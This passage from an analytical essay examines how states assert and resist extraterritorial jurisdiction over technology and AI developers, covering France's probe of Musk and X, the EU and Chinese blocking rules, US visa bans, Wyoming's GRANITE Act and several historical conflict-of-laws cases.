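Musk did not appear on 20 April, Turki (2026) reported in *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*. On 6 May prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which handed the case to investigating judges. The prosecutor's office asked those judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Parquet de Paris, 2026). If the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation. Their absence may therefore delay the case without ending it.

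Musk had apparently still not been charged by late August. Noude (2026) reported then in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime unit and led the Durov investigation, was calling in a forthcoming book for formal charges.

The American free-speech objection is stronger for some of the allegations than for others. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France but protected speech in the United States, so an extradition request based on it would fail for lack of dual criminality. Distributing child abuse images is a serious crime in both countries. Since 2025, US federal law has also made it a crime to knowingly publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. France would still have to show that Musk himself knowingly helped commit the crimes. Even if a court found the legal conditions met, the US Secretary of State could refuse to surrender him.

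Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, sees no real chance that Musk would have been arrested in Paris as Durov was, partly because Musk is American and has his government's support. That is a sound political forecast, but Musk's best protection is still to stay out of France, because a French judge would have the same legal power over him at Le Bourget as over Durov.

French prosecutors have also tried to interest American authorities in the case. In March, Brousse's unit sent them two reports, including one to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. The prosecutors suspected that someone had stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of Musk's companies before a share listing, according to Fortune (2026).

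American states have since acted for their own reasons. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp and its new owner, SpaceX, over Grok's images, alleging that the companies chose weak safeguards to attract users, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026). The lawsuits cannot send anyone to prison, but the state courts can order American companies to produce documents that Paris may never see.

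The European Commission is in a stronger position than the Paris prosecutors because it can collect fines from X's European business without American help. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking EU transparency rules. But the US Department of Justice announced in September 2026 that the US government had applied to join the court case in Luxembourg on the side of X and Musk (*United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026).

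### Pressure that works from home

A state that cannot reach a defendant abroad can still use its powers at home, such as refusing to renew a citizen's passport, which she may need for a residence permit as well as for travel. This can backfire, as it did when the United States cancelled Edward Snowden's passport in June 2013, after he leaked intelligence secrets. He ended up stuck in Moscow, and Russia gave him asylum.

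Travel is a risk for any named suspect, as Durov and de Sousa found, and Manus's founders too when China reportedly stopped them from leaving. Family and property give a citizen reasons to come back. A court may seize her flat, but a government that threatens her parents commits an abuse itself, and some governments do threaten the parents of critics abroad.

Licences matter to companies that need permission to sell something. Payment and cloud providers can cut off almost any business, but the largest providers are American, so the United States can use them far more easily than Uruguay can. These providers also tend to act on suspicion, which harms customers who have done nothing wrong.

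In the table, "home" is the state bringing the case. The anonymous modifier is someone who altered published model weights and released them under a false name.

| Defendant | Passport | Travel | Family and assets at home | Licences | Payment and cloud providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen abroad | Strong if she needs to renew it | Strong if she visits home or a state that would extradite her | Strong if she has property or close relatives there | Useful if her profession requires one | Useful if she runs an online business |
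| Home company's foreign subsidiary | Only for managers who are citizens | Useful against managers who visit | Strong, because the parent has property at home | Strong if the parent needs licences | Strong if the parent controls the accounts |
| Foreign company with local sales | None | Useful against managers who visit | Useful if it has local property or customers owe it money | Strong if it needs permission to sell | Strong for local payments and hosting |
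| Foreign company without local sales | None | Weak unless its managers visit | Usually none | None | Weak unless its providers do business at home |
| Anonymous modifier of open weights | None until someone identifies her | None until someone identifies her | None until someone identifies her | None | Hosts can remove the file and payments may reveal her name, but other copies remain |

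## Conflicts with other states

The engineer from B lives in C, so both states can put pressure on her, and their demands may differ. Sometimes their claims only overlap. If she released her medical system knowing that it was dangerous, both could prosecute her. Two trials may be unfair, but she could have avoided them by not releasing the system. It is worse if B orders her to hand over her test records and C forbids her to send them abroad, because she then breaks one state's law whatever she does.

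In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the US Supreme Court relied on the distinction between conduct that foreign law allows and conduct that it requires. American plaintiffs accused London reinsurers of conspiring to make American insurers offer narrower cover. The reinsurers replied that British law allowed what they had done. The Court saw no true conflict, because British law did not require their conduct and they could have obeyed both countries' laws.

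That view always favors the stricter state's law and gives too little weight to the other state's interest. If C allows large training runs because it wants the research, B's ban on its own nationals conducting them obstructs C's policy, even though nobody has to break C's law to obey the ban.

### Who goes first

Customary law does not determine whether B or C should try the engineer, because no ground of jurisdiction outranks another. In practice, the state that has her in custody usually tries her first.

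States can agree on an order of priority. A 1951 treaty on NATO forces sets one for cases where a soldier is stationed in another member's territory and both states have jurisdiction. The soldier's own state has the first right to try him if he was on duty, or if his only victims belonged to its forces or their families. The host state has the first right in most other cases. An AI treaty could similarly give the first claim to the state where the developer worked and the second to her state of nationality.

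When several states pursue the same offence, most treaties provide only for consultation. The Budapest and UN cybercrime conventions both take this approach, and neither specifies what happens if the talks fail. Prosecutors in the EU have more guidance, because Eurojust, the agency that helps them cooperate, advises them to presume that a case should be prosecuted where most of the crime or most of the loss occurred.

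Without a treaty, judges may hold back out of comity. In 1987 the American Law Institute tried to make this a rule in its third Restatement, which required states to legislate reasonably even when they had a ground of jurisdiction, and advised a state to defer if another's interest was clearly greater. The 2018 Restatement no longer treats that balancing as a requirement of international law, though it keeps reasonableness as a guide to interpreting American statutes. The change was sensible because a judge in B is badly placed to decide whether C's interest in a training run outweighs B's interest in stopping it.

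A defendant has a better argument if a foreign government compelled her to break the law. In 2005 American buyers began suing Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices. The companies argued, with support from China's commerce ministry, that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. They lost at trial and were ordered to pay about $147 million. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that American judges need not treat a foreign government's account of its own law as conclusive. In 2021 an appeals court found that Chinese law did require the conduct and ended the case on comity grounds. The defence succeeded, but only after sixteen years of litigation, which most engineers could not afford.

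### Two trials for one act

The rule against double jeopardy, which bars trying someone twice for the same offence, usually does not prevent a second trial in another state. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains such a rule, but in 1987 the UN Human Rights Committee decided that it applies only within a single state. The complaint came from an Italian who had served a sentence in Switzerland and was then convicted in Italy over the same ransom money.

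In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the US Supreme Court reaffirmed that two sovereigns may each punish the same act. The majority relied directly on passive personality in its example of an American murdered abroad. The country where the murder happened has an interest in keeping the peace on its territory, and the United States has an interest in protecting its national, so a trial in that country need not prevent one in the United States.

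Europe is the main exception. Under the Schengen Convention, once a person's case has finally ended in one member state, another cannot prosecute her for the same acts, as long as any sentence has been served, is being served or can no longer be enforced. If C were Germany, a completed trial there would normally protect the engineer from prosecution in B if B were Spain, but not if B were the United States.

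### Trailers for China, compressors for Siberia

Some of the most serious conflicts arise when a state tries to regulate foreign subsidiaries because its own nationals control them.

Fruehauf-France, a trailer maker about two-thirds American-owned, agreed to supply 60 trailers to the French truck maker Berliet, which planned to sell them to China. American law banned trade with China, so in January 1965 the US Treasury ordered the parent company, Fruehauf of Detroit, to have the contract cancelled. Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract and threatened to claim heavy damages.

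The French directors went to court, which appointed an administrator to run Fruehauf-France for three months and carry out the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May, partly because cancelling the contract could have ruined the company and eliminated more than 600 jobs. The Treasury then dropped the matter, reasoning that the parent no longer controlled the subsidiary. The Treasury had addressed its order to a genuine American national, but its power over the subsidiary depended on the parent's control, which a French court could suspend.

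The dispute returned on a much larger scale in 1982, when the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. President Ronald Reagan had restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment after Poland's communist government imposed martial law. In June he extended the restrictions to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to those making equipment under American licences. The European Community protested that this broke international law. It cited *Barcelona Traction* for the view that a company has the nationality of the state where it was incorporated.

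Britain forbade four companies to comply with the American rule. France ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors, and the United States responded by cutting the subsidiary off from American goods and technology. In September a court in The Hague ordered another American-owned company, Sensor Nederland, to deliver equipment it had promised to a French buyer. The judge considered nationality, the protective principle and effects, and found that none of them justified applying the rule to a Dutch company.

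Reagan lifted the restrictions in November, after talks with allies about a common policy on trade with the Soviet Union. No international court had ruled on them. An American order to an AI laboratory in Paris, based only on the laboratory's Californian ownership, could lead to similar bargaining. Rival states may find it harder to reach a settlement.

### Europe's ban on obeying American sanctions

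A blocking statute forbids or penalises compliance with another state's extraterritorial measures. Britain used an early one in 1982, and the EU adopted its own in 1996 after Congress threatened foreign companies over dealings with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The EU statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American laws and stops European courts from enforcing judgments based on them. Anyone who suffers a loss because of those laws can claim compensation from whoever caused it. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.

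Companies have often yielded to American pressure despite the EU's blocking statute. In 2018 the EU extended the statute to the sanctions on Iran that the United States reimposed when it left the Iran nuclear deal. The French oil company Total still withdrew from a large Iranian gas project that year. American banks took part in more than 90% of Total's financing.

In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a German phone company that had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank. About half of the revenue of the company's parent group came from the United States. The Court held that a company may normally end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. National judges must also consider whether undoing the termination would cause the company disproportionate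 losses. A well-advised company that doesn't disclose its reasons may therefore be able to satisfy both the United States and the EU.

### China's two blocking systems

China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules in January 2021, drawing on the European model. The rules cover foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with a third country. Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026) explains that an affected company must report the measure within 30 days. Officials then assess the measure, and the ministry may forbid companies to comply with it.

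The ministry first used this power on 2 May 2026, when it ordered that American sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of buying Iranian oil "shall not be recognized, enforced or observed". Stephenson Harwood points out that the order does not protect ships or ports sanctioned under the same American programmes. The order binds foreign nationals in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). A foreign bank's Shanghai subsidiary risks Chinese penalties and a lawsuit if it freezes a refinery's account, and American penalties if it leaves the account open. Chinese parties can apply for an exemption.

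By then China also had a broader instrument, State Council Decree 835. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 7 April 2026, and it took effect on publication on 13 April. Xinhua published *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) the same day. Some law firms give 7 April as the effective date.

The decree covers more than trade with third countries, though the 2021 rules still take precedence for that trade. The Ministry of Justice leads efforts to identify improper foreign measures, according to White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations*. Article 6, translated in Sinocism's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), requires officials to consider international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection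 with the conduct, and any harm to China or its citizens and companies. They may also consider "other factors", which gives them wide discretion. Once the ministry announces that a measure is improper, nobody may implement it or help others implement it.

In CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), two Chinese lawyers explain that China imposes administrative penalties for complying with a foreign measure only on those who disobey a prohibition order addressed to them. These penalties, which an announcement alone does not trigger, include fines, limits on trade and data transfers, and restrictions on entering or leaving China. Even without a prohibition order, Chinese citizens and companies can sue anyone whose compliance harms them.

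Such lawsuits have already begun under an older law against foreign sanctions. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes two cases brought by Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, against the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks. Haiyue had sent about $40 million through the banks to a Hong Kong oil company that the United States later sanctioned, and the money never arrived. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai have accepted the cases but not yet decided them.

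Decree 835 also creates a "malicious entity list" of foreigners who promote foreign measures of this kind or help carry them out. China can refuse them visas, freeze their property and forbid people in China to deal with them. Reed Smith notes that China can extend these restrictions to organisations that those listed control or help to run. The lawyers writing for CTILS expect the list to include mainly politicians, think tanks and scholars, but the decree's wording also covers companies.

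The ministry has used the decree against two EU investigations into foreign subsidies. In May it blocked cooperation with requests for information in a case about Nuctech, which makes security scanners. In August it did the same in a case about a $2.5 billion bid by the online retailer JD.com for a German electronics chain. A ministry spokesperson objected that the EU had demanded "extensive and unnecessary information located in China" (Global Times, *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe*, 2026).

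Governments could stop developers from giving documents to foreign AI regulators. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If a Chinese developer keeps its training records in Hangzhou, the Chinese government could forbid it to hand them over. The Commission could then restrict the model in Europe, but it might never learn how the developer trained it.

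### An American at a laboratory in Hangzhou

Suppose an American citizen works for an AI laboratory in Hangzhou. The US Commerce Department believes the laboratory's new model is for military intelligence, so it tells US persons that they need a licence to work on it. The department refuses her a licence. If she knowingly keeps working on the model, she could go to prison. The Chinese Ministry of Justice then announces that the American measure is improper.

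The United States has a strong claim to jurisdiction here because she is a US citizen. Its sanctions on the refineries are harder to justify when they threaten a foreign bank for dealing with a foreign company. But under Decree 835, an appropriate connection is only one factor, so officials could condemn even a clear case of active personality jurisdiction, which is based on the nationality of the person who acted.

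Whether she can obey both states depends on what counts as implementing the American measure. Chinese law generally lets an employee resign on thirty days' notice without giving a reason. Resigning this way may comply with Chinese law, but working through the notice period could break American law. If she stops work at once and tells the laboratory that the US government ordered her to, the laboratory may have grounds to sue her.

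If the ministry issues a prohibition order that forbids her to stop work, she cannot obey both states. If she disobeys the order, she could be fined or kept from leaving China. Article 6 lets "Chinese citizens or organizations" ask for permission to comply with a foreign measure, but it does not mention foreigners, so she may have no way to request it.

If she keeps working because of the order, she could tell an American court that China compelled her. The vitamin C case supports that defence, but it was a civil case and she would face a criminal charge. Prosecutors would ask why she had not left earlier. Her defence would be much stronger for the weeks after the order than for the months before it.

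Each government could avoid this without giving up its legal position. Commerce could give Americans time to work out their notice, as American sanctions often allow time to wind up contracts. The ministry could ignore individual resignations and focus on companies that cut off Chinese customers.

### Visa bans and a bill in Wyoming

The United States resists foreign regulation partly through visa policy. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreign officials who "censor" Americans. The policy covers officials who demand that American platforms adopt worldwide moderation rules, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. TIME's *New U.S. Visa Restrictions Target Foreign Officials Over Social Media ‘Censorship’* identified one target as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to remove illegal content.

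In December 2025, the US State Department barred five people from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and two leaders of HateAid, a German group that works against online abuse (Fortune, 2025). France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, replied that the EU's Digital Services Act "has absolutely no extraterritorial reach" (Michigan Public, 2025). This is too strong, because although the Act regulates services offered in Europe, a company may find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere. The same month, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named the AI developer Mistral among possible targets.

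A state can impose a visa ban without jurisdiction over Europe because it controls its own border. China's malicious-entity list also includes visa bans. Both measures pressure individuals for carrying out or supporting their own governments' laws, which could discourage a regulator who hopes to work or study abroad.

A Wyoming bill, the GRANITE Act, would have gone further. ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026) divides it into a "shield" and a "sword". The shield would have stopped state courts from enforcing foreign judgments against speech that the US Constitution protects. According to Tech Policy Press, it would also have forbidden state employees to help foreign investigators in such cases, even under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The sword would have let Americans sue the foreign governments and regulators responsible.

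Wyoming's House of Representatives passed the GRANITE Act by 46 votes to 12 in February 2026, according to *Wyoming GRANITE Act PASSES in the Wyoming House of Representatives, 46-12* by Byrne (2026), an advocate of the bill. LegiList, a legislative tracker, lists the bill as having failed on 3 March (*Wyoming GRANITE Act*, 2026).

The provision in Wyoming's GRANITE Act for suing foreign governments would probably not have worked. Federal law gives foreign governments immunity from most lawsuits, and a state cannot create new exceptions, as R Street Institute's *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act* explains. Congress could create them, and Byrne favours a federal version, according to Reason (2026). The provision against enforcing foreign judgments over protected speech is legally stronger, but it would add little protection against regulators' fines, which American courts already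 decline to collect. It could matter more to private claimants. If courts treated a chatbot's answers as protected speech, a patient who won damages abroad over a dangerous dose recommended by a chatbot might find it harder to collect them in Wyoming.

### Laws made by someone else's voters

If accepted, Criddle's democratic objection to extraterritorial laws would prevent many of these conflicts by limiting states' power to legislate. He bases it on the right of self-determination that human rights treaties give every people, which he interprets as including the right to choose the laws that govern it. He thinks regulating foreigners abroad is wrong even if the rules are good, and even if nobody enforces them, because people may still obey for fear of what could happen when they travel.

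Criddle requires both a genuine connection and that the people governed have accepted the rule, for example by joining a treaty against hostage-taking. Laws based only on effects, passive personality or the protective principle often fail this test. His examples of legal imperialism include American competition law and European rules for technology companies, as well as Chinese and Russian laws against critics.

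Criddle's argument is hard to accept as an account of existing law. Many states make laws of this kind, and other states usually object that the connection is too weak, not that the law violates self-determination. The argument also overlooks that if C allows a dangerous model that could injure people in F, F's voters had no say in that decision either. Criddle answers that states can protect themselves in other ways, such as by negotiating treaties, but negotiations can take years and F may need protection sooner. His argument is better as a reason for restraint, especially when countries disagree about whether the conduct is wrong.

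Active personality escapes the objection only when the person bound by the law can vote against it. Criddle's exemption for expatriates therefore works for the American in Hangzhou, who can vote in federal elections, but not for a colleague with a US green card, who is also a US person but cannot vote. Most Irish citizens abroad cannot vote for their parliament, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out wherever they live. The exemption also fails when a state uses the control test to bind a foreign subsidiary, as the United States did in 1982.

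Voters in the host country may also object. If state B forbids its nationals to work at a laboratory in state C, the ban may shut down a project that C's people wanted. Criddle replies that self-determination gives a people no exclusive right to decide which laws govern the foreigners living among them. This argument is persuasive when the ban affects one engineer, but less so if nationals of a single powerful state hold most of the key jobs in C's industry.

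### Exiles and small states

Active personality is most dangerous for citizens who have fled their government. Saad Almadi, a dual Saudi-American citizen, lived in Florida and posted a few tweets criticizing the Saudi government. Saudi authorities arrested him when he visited Riyadh in November 2021, and a court sentenced him to sixteen years in prison. They released him in 2023 but did not let him leave the country until late 2025. His American passport gave him little protection because Saudi Arabia could treat him as its own national.

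Governments can also pursue foreign critics on grounds other than nationality. Hong Kong's national security law of 2020 applies to anyone anywhere, and the authorities soon sought Samuel Chu, an American citizen who had campaigned for Hong Kong from the United States. China Daily's *China rejects 'long-arm jurisdiction' criticism of new ethnic unity law* (June 2026) reported that China had rejected criticism of its new law as "long-arm jurisdiction", a complaint China regularly makes about American laws.

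An AI law could serve the same purpose. A government could forbid its citizens, wherever they are, to release a chatbot that discusses a banned subject or to help a foreign laboratory expose the government's surveillance. It could also omit the dual criminality requirement, as the model clause on dangerous training does. C would probably refuse to extradite the developer, but she might still lose her passport or fear for her parents. Democracies would be in a better position to object if they dropped the requirement only for AI work that threatens many lives, and never for rules on what a chatbot may say.

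Powerful states also gain more from these rules. Companies take a blocking order from China seriously because they want to keep doing business there. If Uruguay forbade its banks to obey American sanctions, the banks would probably obey them anyway to keep their access to dollars.

Active personality favours countries with many AI companies and researchers to regulate. A country whose people only use foreign systems may have to rely on passive personality when a system injures one of them abroad, and other states are less likely to help it enforce that claim.
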